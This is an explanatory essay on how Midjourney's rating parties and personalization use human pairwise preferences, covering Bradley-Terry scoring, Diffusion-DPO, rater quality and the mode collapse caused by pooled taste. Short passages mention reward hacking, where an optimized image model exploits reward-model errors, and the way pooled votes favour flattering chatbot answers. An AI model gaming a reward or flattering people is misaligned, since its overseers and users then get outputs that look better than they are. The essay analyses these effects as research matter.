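# Midjourney's rating parties and personalization: learning from what users find beautiful

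## How an image model learns from choices between two pictures

Midjourney, founded by David Holz (Pillay, 2025), generates images from written prompts. Before major releases it holds rating parties, in which users repeatedly pick the more beautiful of two images, and it uses their choices to shape its models. Since June 2024 it has also used a person's own choices to tune images for that person. Midjourney has published no technical paper on either system, but researchers who work on open models have published a good deal on how large numbers of such choices can change the pictures a model produces.

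Most of that research concerns diffusion models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes two processes. The first gradually adds random noise to a training picture until only noise remains. The second reverses this, using a neural network that learns to estimate the noise in a picture so that a program can remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each of many steps until a picture is left. The network also takes the prompt as input at each step, so the final picture depends on the prompt as well as the starting noise.

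A prompt specifies very little of the image. "A home" leaves open the country, season, light, camera distance, and whether the image should look like a photograph or a watercolour, so the model has to choose. Ordinary training leads it to choose what is common in the training images, which isn't necessarily what people like. Midjourney wrote in *Personalization (--p)*, the announcement of its personal tuning feature, that much of every prompt remains "unspoken" and that its algorithms usually fill the gap with "the combined biases and preferences of our community".

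### Turning choices into scores

A click on the left-hand picture is a thin piece of information. It carries no measure of how much better that picture was, and another person (or the same person a day later) might have clicked on the right. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every image a score $s$ and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two scores:

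$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

If pictures A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances. The model also assumes that gaps add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A should beat C 88% of the time, though real people's choices may not fit this pattern.

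Researchers can estimate scores from choices by running the formula backwards. If 73 people out of 100 prefer A to B, a score gap of about 1 makes that outcome most likely. But most generated images appear in only a handful of comparisons, and new images have appeared in none, so a table of scores would be nearly useless. Researchers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an image and outputs a score. For each recorded choice, the training program uses the network's scores to calculate the probability of the choice the person made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network scored the chosen image 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the chosen image 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong. Over many thousands of choices, the scores come to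 reflect the features that tend to get an image chosen.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected such choices publicly through a web app where anyone could write a prompt and get two images. The user picked one or declared a tie, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, the researchers also tried showing four images at once, and two images with no ties allowed, but two images with ties gave better engagement and better agreement between raters. They recruited through social media rather than paying crowd workers, and banned users who judged implausibly fast. By the time they wrote the paper, they had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. They ran their experiments on a filtered set of 583,747 training examples.

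Kirstain and colleagues used these choices to train a reward model, PickScore, by adjusting CLIP, an existing network that measures how well an image and a text match. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. On choices the model had not seen, PickScore predicted the user's preference with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators, 60.8% for unadjusted CLIP and 56.8% for random guessing, which exceeds 50% because the scoring gives partial credit around ties. The researchers call PickScore "superhuman" because it beat the annotators. That word is generous, since the annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues, guessing what a stranger had wanted from the stranger's own prompt. The comparison does show that taste is hard to guess from outside, but that a fair amount of it is predictable. The researchers also noticed that the image PickScore scored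 highest was often prettier than the one CLIP scored highest, and sometimes followed the prompt less faithfully.

### Changing the image model

A reward model can be useful without any change to the image model. Kirstain and colleagues generated many candidates for a prompt, from varied noise and slightly altered wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the plain model's output 71.4% of the time. But this method takes extra computing for every picture, and the image model never improves. Researchers have published two main ways to train the preference into the image model itself.

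One is to optimize against the reward model. The image model generates pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues give the goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(c,x)$ is the reward for image $x$ under prompt $c$, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each image by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, an image with one extra point of reward becomes 2.7 times likelier relative to its rival. With $\beta = 0.5$ it becomes 7.4 times likelier.

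Researchers can approach that solution for diffusion models in several ways. Some treat each denoising step as a decision and reinforce the decisions that led to high scores. Others trace the score back through the denoising steps and adjust the network directly, which is more efficient but uses a lot of memory. Either way, the reward model only estimates what people like, and hard optimization exploits its errors. Images can then score higher but look worse, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty term guards against this but also limits how far the model can improve.

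The other route, direct preference optimization (DPO), came from work on language models. It skips the reward model and trains the image model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. In the ideal solution above, training multiplies each image's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the reward equals $\beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two images' rewards, so the constant cancels and the image model can take the place of the reward model.

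The probability that a diffusion model will produce a given image is hard to compute, so Diffusion-DPO uses the model's errors in estimating noise instead. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) explains the method clearly. The program adds noise to both images of a pair, and the training model and the frozen copy each estimate that noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen copy has an error of 0.50 on each image, while the training model has an error of 0.48 on the preferred image and 0.51 on the rejected one. The training model has improved by 0.02 on the preferred image and got worse by 0.01 on the rejected one, a gap of 0.03. The program multiplies this gap by a constant and uses the result as the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. With a constant of 100, the difference is 3, and the formula gives the preferred image a 95% chance of being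 chosen. Training adjusts the model to raise that chance. Errors of 0.52 and 0.55 would produce the same gap, so the method can count a model as better even when it has become worse at denoising both images.

Diffusion-DPO needs less computation and is more stable than optimizing against a reward model, and Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known open model, used it. But it depends heavily on the pairs it is trained on, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues addressed this weakness. They note that a pair records which image won but not by how much, and leaves out any other candidates for the same prompt. Their method scores a group of images with a reward model and trains on all of them at once. It beat strong pair-based methods on two older versions of Stable Diffusion.

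Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that ranking one flawed picture above another gives little guidance about what a good picture would be. Both images in a typical pair come from a model, and even the winner may have mangled details or unnatural colour. They also found that optimizing against reward models raised preference scores but made the style of the images more uniform. They trained on only 512 pairs, each a professional photograph and a deliberately damaged copy, and got results competitive with the usual methods on automated measures. Human choices between generated images are evidently useful, but other sources can provide this kind of training signal, perhaps more efficiently.

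### Ratings and enlargements

The feedback described so far has been explicit, meaning that people were asked a question and answered it. Midjourney also has a great deal of implicit feedback, which people give while doing something else. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied the service in early 2023, it answered a prompt on the chat platform Discord with a grid of four images, and a user who liked one could ask for an enlarged version, an "upscale". That request looks a lot like a vote for one image over the other three. It can be modeled with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. Under this model, an image whose score is 1 above three equal rivals should be picked about 48% of the time.

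In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted in April of that year, Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, guessed that Midjourney had been doing reinforcement learning from human feedback on a massive scale, possibly the largest ever for image generation. Fan argued that upscales were easy to collect and that it would be "a huge waste" not to use them as a reward signal. More users would mean better training, which would bring in more users. The reasoning is sensible, but Fan cited no inside knowledge.

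Upscales are also a noisier signal than they look. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected 693,528 prompts from one of Midjourney's public Discord channels between 23 January and 1 March 2023. After they removed prompts that were not in English or that included pictures, 169,620 remained, from 30,394 users. Users upscaled an image from about a quarter of these prompts. The researchers treated an upscale as a sign of satisfaction, but acknowledged that people sometimes enlarge an image because it is so bad it is funny. The rest of the prompts are harder to interpret, since a user who enlarges nothing may have disliked all four images or just left.

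The researchers were mainly interested in how people change their prompts. They sorted the prompts into 107,051 threads, each one a user's successive attempts at a single picture, and followed the 645 threads that ran to ten attempts or more. As a thread went on, its prompts got longer, repeated words more often, and used more of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add no evident content to the scene. Prompts that led to upscales differed from the rest in the same ways, averaging 16.7 words against 14.8.

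Don-Yehiya and colleagues find some support for two explanations. People may notice that they left out details and add them, or they may learn, perhaps without noticing, to write in the style that gets good pictures from this particular model. The magic words are the best evidence for the second explanation. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* also reports that later prompts were more predictable to GPT-2, a small language model. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 is a different model from Midjourney and longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway. The effects are also small. A classifier that saw only the prompt could tell upscaled from non-upscaled cases 58.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

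Still, the second explanation raises a worry about using upscales as training data. Users might find that "8K" helps, add it to their prompts, and upscale the results. A company that trains on those upscales will then teach its next model that people ask for pictures this way and want results like these. The next model learns the old model's quirks as human preferences, and the quirks get stronger. The researchers call for caution, though they did not train a model to test whether this happens. Rating parties avoid only part of the problem. Raters judge images for prompts they did not write, but in *V8 Rating Party!*, Midjourney told them that the images came from "random community prompts", and the community wrote those prompts after years of practice with Midjourney.

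### What Midjourney has disclosed

Midjourney openly says that it trains on its users' judgments. Its *AB2013 Documentation*, a notice it publishes under a California law and last updated on 20 January 2026, lists "human-provided annotations, ratings, and preferences to help reinforce model learning" among its training data. It also lists data that users provide through their use of the service. That could include upscales, which would fit Fan's guess, but the notice does not mention them.

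Midjourney's other statements describe its aims for the ratings. Holz was already talking in September 2023 about asking everyone to rate images to produce a version 5.5, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on model development*. Later, in *Rank images from all time!*, Midjourney asked for rankings of pictures from all its past versions, hoping to get some of the "old MJ magic" into new models. According to its *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, it ran a day of comparisons for version 8 on prompts that ask for lettering, to see whether it could "tune the typography and text performance". In *High-res rating*, it asked for help making versions 8.1 and 8.2 more beautiful at full resolution.

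"Tune" is about the most technical word Midjourney uses in these statements. It does not explain in them whether it fits a reward model or trains directly on pairs, how it weighs a deliberate rating against an upscale, or how far it lets a new model drift from the old one in pursuit of higher scores. The phrase "reinforce model learning" is too vague to show that the company uses reinforcement learning. Its statements are consistent with optimization against a reward model, Diffusion-DPO, or some private mixture of the two.

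## How the rating parties work and what they measure

A rating party takes place on a web page. In *V7 Rating Party!*, a notice for version 7, Midjourney asked users to look at two images at a time and select the more beautiful one, "based on your own personal aesthetic taste". On a computer, the 1 key picks the left image, 2 picks the right, and 3 skips the pair. The images come from random community prompts, and some are unsuitable for work, so there is also a button for reporting an image.

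Raters can press the 3 key to skip a pair when they aren't sure which image is better. They can also skip when they like neither, according to Midjourney's help page *Complete Tasks*. A skip can therefore mean that the rater found the two images equally good or equally bad, and Midjourney has not said whether it learns anything from skips.

### Why the early pictures are bad

The images in a first rating round are probably a poor preview of the new model. Midjourney called the version 7 images "plain/boring/unopinionated/bad" and said this would help its system learn what new things the community wants. It gave a fuller reason in June 2025, while preparing its first video model. In *Video rating party! Round 2*, it warned that the new clips were even more broken than the last batch, and said that giving the model more "freedom" to do bad things also helps it learn "the widest possible range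 of beauty" from raters.

This makes sense because preference training mostly reweights the images a model can already produce. If the model has a strong house style, nearly every pair will show two versions of that style, and raters can't vote for anything else. A plainer model can offer more variety. Failed images are probably useful too, because a reward model has little basis for scoring mangled hands low if they rarely lose comparisons in its training data.

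Midjourney also insists, in capitals, that the images are "NOT representative" of the coming release. The ratings will have changed the model by then.

### From version 4 to version 8.2

Midjourney has held rating parties since at least version 4. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney v5 launching this week, see some alpha version images* (2023), the version 4 party took place about two weeks before the alpha test. Ars Technica's *"Too easy"—Midjourney tests dramatic new version of its AI image generator* (2022) reported that the test began on a Saturday (5 November 2022), so the party must have been in late October. The version 5 party followed in March 2023. On 13 March one subscriber, Buntworthy (2023), posted some favourite images from it and urged others to join and rate images.

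Midjourney held a rating party for version 6 in late 2023. In the announcement, which Geeky Gadgets reprinted, Midjourney admitted that most of the new model's improvements, such as better prompt understanding and text rendering, were "hard to notice here".

The version 7 ranking was open by the end of March 2025, when Systematiq AI's newsletter *AI'S MOST DISRUPTIVE WEEK OF 2025 + Midjourney V7* (2025) invited readers to take part. The model was out by 5 April, as Buntz reported in *MidJourney launches V7 amid fierce competition in AI image generation market* (2025). The version 8 party took place in February 2026, and its final round had begun by 21 February, according to 2236-io's *Midjourney V8 Entering Final Testing Phase, Release Imminent* (2026).

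For both of these versions, Midjourney split the party into rounds with different purposes:

| Purpose | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what is "bad" | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Improve lettering | No separate round | Round 2, for one day |
| Learn what is "good" | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| Calibrate personalization | Round 3 | Final round, until release |

Raters answered the same question in every round, so the rounds must have differed in the pictures shown. Midjourney dropped its warning about plain and bad images in the second-round notice, *V7 Rating Party*, and did the same for the third round of version 8. Presumably it was now showing better pictures, so that choices would separate the good from the very good. The third-round notice, also titled *V7 Rating Party*, explained that the company chose pairs with strongly different aesthetics for the calibration rounds. A choice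 between two very different looks reveals more about the person choosing, which makes it more useful for a personal profile.

Between launching version 7 and making it the default, Midjourney ran a ranking of images from all its past versions to look for the "old MJ magic". It acknowledged that many people were still "enchanted" by earlier models, and suggested they might miss the colours of version 3, the "vibes" of version 4 or the textures of version 5. It also considered making style modes for version 7 inspired by the old models. Every version from the fourth onward had been through a rating party, yet people still felt that something had been lost. That isn't so surprising, since a party can't reveal that people liked the old model better if it compares the new model's pictures only with one another.

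While preparing aesthetic updates for versions 8.1 and 8.2 in 2026, Midjourney noted that it had never held a ranking party at full 2K resolution, and asked users to compare "raw" images at that size. Fine texture is hard to judge in a small picture, so it may have had little influence on earlier ratings. Version 8.2 launched on 24 July 2026, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026).

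Midjourney has also held rating parties for styles, separate from those for new models. In the second style party, announced in *Style ranking and TV update*, users rated one image at a time because the company wanted to learn about detailed features.

### When the prettier picture is wrong

The lettering round for version 8 is a good test of what the answers measure, because Midjourney wanted to improve typography but still told people to select the image they found more beautiful. The wording may have been an oversight, but those were the directions people had. Midjourney clearly copies text from one notice to the next, since it welcomed people to the third round of version 8 as "ROUND 3 of the V7 image rating party".

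A prompt might ask for a bakery with a sign that reads "FRESH BREAD". One image shows a beautiful shopfront with the sign misspelled as "FRESH BRAED", and the other shows a drab shopfront with the correct spelling. A rater who follows the directions exactly picks the first. Another picks the second because they find that the misspelling ruins the first. A third chooses without reading the sign. Midjourney receives only their clicks, so it can't see the reasons for their choices.

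Suppose that, for a typical rater, better looks are worth 1.5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and correct spelling is worth 0.5. The better-looking shopfront with a misspelled sign then beats the plainer one with a correct sign 73% of the time. If the two shopfronts are equally attractive, the one with the correct sign wins 62% of the time. So ratings of beauty carry some information about spelling, and a round devoted to lettering will collect more of it. But a model trained on these ratings would learn to favor good looks over correct spelling whenever an image can't have both.

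Lettering improved in version 8. The Chinese reviewer 阿真, in *Midjourney V8史诗级更新!40组对比图超大杯实测!*, found that short texts and signs came out right considerably more often than in version 7, and mentioned the February rating round. But 2236-io reported that Midjourney had also rewritten its entire codebase for version 8, so the ratings may have had little to do with the improvement. In October 2026 the company began testing "Thinking Mode", which addresses accuracy directly instead of relying on people's judgments of beauty. According to the notes that Releasebot collects, it looks for places where an image doesn't match the prompt, including errors in text, and generates the image again.

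The same ambiguity affects any pair in which one image is prettier and the other follows the prompt better. Midjourney's directions for image parties mention the prompt only to say where the images came from. On its regular ranking page, which users could visit between parties, the prompts appeared below the images in 2024, and Dataconomy (2024) advised raters to pay close attention to them. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who made 5,445 ratings there in about a week that year, always ignored them, because so many images looked nice but badly failed their prompts that gwern didn't know how to take the prompts into account. Midjourney's *Earn Free Hours*, an older help page for the same kind of ranking, allowed almost any reason for a choice, telling people to go by "appearance, effort, colors, concept, or theme".

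Rapidata's *Beyond Image Preferences* points out that a simple preference doesn't show whether style, realism or faithfulness to the prompt decided it. Rapidata sells annotation services, so it has an interest in recommending more annotation, but the point is sound. The company collected 1.5 million annotations from more than 150,000 people, including separate ratings for style, coherence and faithfulness to the prompt. Similarly, *MJ-Video* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Midjourney despite its name, introduced a video benchmark that covers five aspects of quality. Separate ratings would show that a rater loved the shopfront and noticed the spelling. But they take longer to give, and it is much easier to ask volunteers for a quick choice between two pictures.

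Midjourney changed the question for video. *Video rating party! Round 1* asked people to select the clip that they liked most and that also seemed "reasonably accurate". It told them not to pick extremely broken videos "even if you think they are funny". Before the model's release that June, the company found a serious problem with its video ratings. Some people "clearly like artifacts too much", it wrote in *Real video ranking*, and using their choices sometimes increased the model's error rates. As a compromise, it asked users to rate real videos sampled from around the internet, which would teach the model what motion and composition people like without showing raters the model's mistakes. The problem with the earlier ratings is the best available evidence on what Midjourney's ratings measure, because the company had good reason to want them to work.

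Still images can also be more beautiful but less accurate. According to the CEOInterviews transcript, Holz said in September 2023 that unreleased variants of version 5 had better aesthetics but slightly worse coherence, and he wasn't sure the company liked the tradeoff.

### Who rates, and how carefully

Midjourney opened the version 5 and version 6 rating parties to paying members, so the raters were people who already liked its pictures enough to subscribe, not a sample of the public. Those who took part had also seen the announcement and had time to spare. One user quoted by The Decoder spent a morning rating 2,000 version 5 images. If the morning lasted four hours, that is about seven seconds per image. Unless Midjourney adjusts for how many images each person rates, such a user has a hundred times the influence of someone who rates 20.

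Midjourney does seem to make some adjustment. During the third round for version 7, it asked people to fill out a demographic survey, which it said helps balance its default aesthetics "across all the types of people in our community". It hasn't described the method, which might involve giving more weight to groups that rate less often. The aim is to balance tastes within the community, so people who dislike Midjourney's pictures and never subscribed have no say.

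In the party notices for versions 6, 7 and 8, Midjourney offers no reward and asks people to take the ratings seriously. On the regular ranking page, however, it gave the top 2,000 raters each day a free hour of fast processing time. Rewarding people for the number of ratings encourages them to click quickly, or to have a program click for them. Some time before June 2024, Midjourney announced in *Halting free-gpu rewards* that it was suspending the scheme because of "extensive automation / abuse". It put the abuse at "perhaps as much as 50%", without making clear whether it meant half of the raters or half of the ratings. It said it would now rely on "altruism and fun".

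Midjourney soon brought back the free hours, evidently because altruism and fun didn't produce enough ratings. It announced their return in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, along with new systems for detecting bots and a threat to ban people who used bots or pressed buttons at random. Midjourney's help page still lists the reward but doesn't specify whether ratings from a party count toward it. *Style ranking* announced a later ranking of styles that gave a free hour a day to the top 1,000 raters.

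Random clicking shrinks the estimated gap between two images' scores, but with enough ratings the order will still be right. Suppose that 90% of careful raters prefer image A to image B, but half of all ratings come from bots that choose at random. A then wins 70% of the comparisons, and the estimated gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.85. A taste that many raters share is harder to deal with. If many people enjoy broken videos, collecting more ratings only makes the company more certain that broken videos are good.

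Midjourney also tests whether raters are paying attention. Gwern passed dozens of these checks and found them "downright insulting" after the first six or twelve. The same images kept coming back, which gwern considered a waste, though repeats could help the company check whether a rater is consistent. Gwern also got into the daily top group easily, and took this as a sign that there were too few raters. All of this comes from one person's week on the regular ranking page, so the parties may have been better run.

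Gwern's main complaint was about the choice of pairs. When a rater chooses between a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting, Midjourney can't tell whether they are reacting to the subject, the medium or the colours. Gwern wanted pairs that differed only in aesthetics, and whose results the system couldn't already predict. A comparison with two equally likely answers yields one bit of information, while one with a 95% predictable answer yields less than 0.29 bits. This is a strong criticism of a system that has to learn one person's taste from a few hundred clicks. It matters less for a party, where Midjourney can average over many people and many random pairs. Fatigue may be more of a problem there. After a lot of ratings, gwern had to make an effort to avoid always choosing the glossy, unoriginal picture.

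Midjourney does not appear to have published the total number of ratings or raters. The numbers of rewarded raters don't show how many people took part, since they only set how many could win.

### How much credit the ratings deserve

In *V8 Alpha*, Midjourney thanked everyone for the pre-release parties, said it was still working on the default aesthetics, and asked people to mark their own version 8 images as liked or disliked. In *Version 8.2*, it promised images that are more "creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh", far fewer random low-quality results, and a better understanding of personal taste. It credited users with helping to bring about these improvements, thanking them for "rating images to make this possible".

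The ratings may well have been essential, but Midjourney's thank-you note isn't evidence of that. Midjourney reported no measurements with these promises and did not say what else it had changed since version 8.1. Users have enjoyed comparing party images with the finished model's since version 4, but Midjourney deliberately makes the early images plain or bad, so almost any release would look much better. To measure what the ratings contributed, Midjourney would have to train two models that differed only in whether they used the ratings, then ask people to compare the results without knowing which was which. It has not published results from such a test.

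## What happens when many people's tastes are pooled

Midjourney's default style is the look a picture gets when the prompt and settings don't ask for another. Gwern describes it as "mode-collapsed", meaning that different requests get similar pictures, with a bias towards "tons of colors" and single centred figures, especially sexualized women. The essay *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) lists shiny surfaces, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds as features of a wider "AI look", and finds them in pictures from OpenAI and Google as well.

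One explanation for the lack of variety is that the ratings are pooled. People's tastes differ, so pooling their votes gives the highest scores to images that offend few people and catch the eye in a quick comparison. A model trained to raise that score makes increasingly similar images.

Holz has accepted part of this. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year*, he told users that the "Midjourney look" comes from filling the gaps in prompts with the community's general preferences. Gwern's *‘Midjourney’ directory*, a page of links, lists an item by Holz under the label "The perverse effect of optimizing for user ratings of images". The label is gwern's, so it isn't evidence that Holz considers the effect perverse.

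### How much tastes differ

Pooling people's votes would lose little if they mostly agreed about pictures. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from about 200 people. Fifteen people rated each image on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Earlier collections of AI-generated images mostly had one to four ratings per image, too few to show how far people disagree about the same picture.

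The researchers used these ratings to train PAMELA, a model that predicts how much a particular person will like an image. For a new person, PAMELA takes 15 images they have already rated, finds the five people in the training data with the most similar taste, and blends what it learned about them. In tests on new people, it correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a strong reward model that gives each image the same score for everyone. At predicting the average rating, the two were almost level, at 68.0% and 67.7%.

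Knowing whose taste you are predicting adds only two percentage points of accuracy, so a lot of taste must be shared. But these figures mix pairs that people agree on with pairs they disagree on. When two people disagree about a pair, a model that gives each image a single score will be right about one person and wrong about the other, which is no better than a coin toss. On such pairs, PAMELA was right 61% of the time for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55% of the time for new people. So individual taste is real but hard to predict, especially from a few ratings.

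Some of the disagreement is probably noise. A rater who places two images very close together on the slider has expressed little preference, but the test still counts it as one. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with close ratings, PAMELA's overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) describes a similar limit for chatbots. Prolific, which recruits people for research, had members of the public in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models and choose between them. From 50,769 clear choices, it could predict the winner only about 66% of the time. The match with PAMELA's figure is presumably a coincidence, since the tasks are so different. Giving one of the predictors a rater's own past reasoning changed accuracy by only about a point. Prolific doesn't know whether the unpredictable third reflects real taste or inconsistency, because it hasn't yet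 given the same people the same comparisons twice.

Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how Prolific's raters judged. If the same is true for pictures, a demographic survey like the one Midjourney ran for version 7 can't capture much of the difference between two people. Midjourney could still use the survey to correct the average. When Maerten and colleagues steered images towards the tastes of younger raters, the colours became more saturated, so a pool with too many young raters might make a default style more saturated too.

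### What a pooled score rewards

Suppose that 60% of raters pick image A, a lavish fantasy painting, over image B, a spare ink drawing, nine times in ten. The other 40% pick B nine times in ten. A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of the comparisons. A model that always makes images like A then fails the 40% of raters who nearly always prefer the drawing.

The pooled result also doesn't show that there are two camps. A 58% win rate could equally mean that everybody slightly prefers A. More votes would make the figure more precise, but the company would have to look at how each person voted to tell the two cases apart.

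Krea, an image-generation company, makes a similar argument in a 2025 write-up quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*. Krea argues that if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawing, merging their choices gives a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy". It thinks pooling works well for anatomy and lettering, where there is a right answer, and badly for taste. The distinction is useful, though Krea had a commercial reason to draw it, since it was launching a model designed to avoid the AI look.

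Pooling can even favor a picture that is nobody's favorite. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the first group's choices give A a score of 2.2 and B a score of 0, and the second group's choices give the reverse. Now add image C, a pleasant sunset that both groups score at 1.7, just below their favorite. C beats A 56% of the time and B 66% of the time. This only happens if both groups like C enough. If they both score it at 1.1, halfway between their scores for A and B, A beats it 55% of the time.

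Quick comparisons may also bias ratings toward vivid pictures. One critic compares them to an electronics shop where every television is set to its brightest. The brightest screen makes the others look dull, but that doesn't mean people want to watch films that way every evening. Similarly, a rater might choose the more colourful picture in every pair and still be sick of colourful pictures by the end.

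There is some evidence that crowds have better taste than this. In Prolific's study, winning answers that were more effective but no longer or more flattering outnumbered those that were less effective but longer or more flattering by about 2.5 to 1. Longer answers had no advantage.

For pictures, Maerten and colleagues ran a more direct test. They had a language model rewrite prompts for up to five rounds, keeping the version whose image got the highest score. When the score came from HPSv3 or Q-Align, another pooled model, the images drifted towards an oversaturated "AI look". People then compared the results without knowing how they had been made. The researchers converted the choices to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players:

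| Image | Rating |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer's own taste with PAMELA | 1065 |
| Tuned to another person's taste with PAMELA | 1038 |
| Not tuned | 1016 |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Tuned with Q-Align | 922 |

By the usual Elo formula, the untuned image would beat the HPSv3 one about 58% of the time. So when these people saw the two side by side, they tended to choose the plainer picture over the glossy one. The reward models predicted people's preferences poorly, which is a different problem from people liking the wrong thing. Images tuned to somebody else's taste also did better than untuned ones, which is more evidence that taste is partly shared. However, the study covered only 18 prompts and six people's tastes, and it changed the prompts rather than the image model.

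### How a slight preference becomes a house style

Even a crowd with good taste can have a small bias that training magnifies. Prolific found that pooled votes favor flattery. A standard step up in flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33. Much of that effect came from differences between the chatbots, and the figure fell to 1.12 once Prolific allowed for how good each one was. In an otherwise even contest, that gives the more flattering answer a 53% chance of winning.

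Nobody would notice a bias that small in a single conversation. But ideal preference training multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With a weak drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, odds of 1.12 roughly triple the more flattering answer's probability relative to the other's.

The same applies to the fantasy painting and the ink drawing. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a score gap of 0.32. If the model starts out making A and B equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ leaves it making A 58% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, which optimizes more strongly for the score, the same votes leave it making A 96% of the time. Pooling hides the minority's taste, but the model still makes many of the minority's pictures unless the optimization is strong.

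With no penalty, they disappear completely. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) points out that common training methods score each image without considering what else the model has produced. A style that scores above average becomes more common, which raises the average that every other style has to beat. Eventually only the highest-scoring style is left, even if its lead was small.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of collapse in open image models. They wrote 3,200 prompts that asked for different kinds of people, styles, layouts and tones. Models optimized by existing methods still produced similar faces and styles, so users couldn't get the variety back by asking for it.

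The researchers blame biases in the reward model they used, which tends to overrate smooth, glossy images. In one example, an oily, overworked image scored highly even though the prompt asked for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt shown to the reward model lowered such scores. Chen and colleagues trained a more general correction of this kind and applied it while optimizing the image model. They report more variety and higher human preference than with the methods they compared it to, so learning from ratings doesn't have to reduce variety.

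Variety does seem to need constant attention. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to turn users' short prompts into detailed ones. Because such a model can settle on one safe style that scores well, the team added a reward for visual differences between images made from the same prompt. Variety quickly collapsed when they tried phasing this reward out, so they kept it throughout.

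A model that seems to have lost its variety may still be able to produce varied pictures. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that two fast open models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, produced very similar pictures each time they were given the same prompt. The researchers got varied images of the same quality by adjusting only the random noise from which each picture starts. Both models are compressed to work in very few steps, which may be why their pictures were so similar.

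Midjourney's users have cruder tools for moving images away from its house style. In the LessWrong thread *Please stop using mediocre AI art in your posts*, one commenter passed on advice to set "stylize" below its default of 100, which weakens the house style but can make images less coherent. Raising the "weird" setting also moves images away from that style. Gwern was grateful for a third setting, "chaos", but feared that the people who most needed it wouldn't use it.

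### The best picture in a batch

Gwern proposes a different training goal. A model that wins more than half of random comparisons typically makes good images, but a person who generates 100 images and keeps one needs the best image to be excellent and doesn't much care about the other 99.

Suppose one model always produces images that a user would score at 7, while another produces images whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The steady model wins 84% of single comparisons. But the best of four images from the erratic model averages 7.1, and the best of 100 averages about 10. Training on random pairs would favor the steady model, even though this user would be better off picking the best of several images from the erratic one.

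The same goal would help people with minority tastes. If a model makes the ink drawing 42% of the time, 89% of four-image grids will contain at least one, compared with about 15% if hard optimization has cut the rate to 4%.

Gwern's proposal is sensible but untested, and Gwern admits that this approach is much harder to train. If only the best image counts, a small improvement to any of the others changes nothing, so training gives no indication of how to adjust them. One reply to Gwern suggested Gumbel-softmax, a mathematical trick that replaces the choice of a single winner with a smooth approximation. Finding the best image is also a problem. Either the user looks through all 100, or a reward model chooses, and a reward model that overrates gloss will choose the glossiest.

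### Other explanations for the look

The look might come from the training images instead. In the write-up quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, Krea found that LAION Aesthetics, a model developers often use to select attractive training images, was "highly biased" towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Critics complain of similar traits in the finished models. Developers make this selection before any rating party, but LAION Aesthetics itself learned from people's ratings, so pooled taste would still influence the look. The model is also a poor guide to what people like. In Maerten and colleagues' tests, it predicted individual choices 51% of the time.

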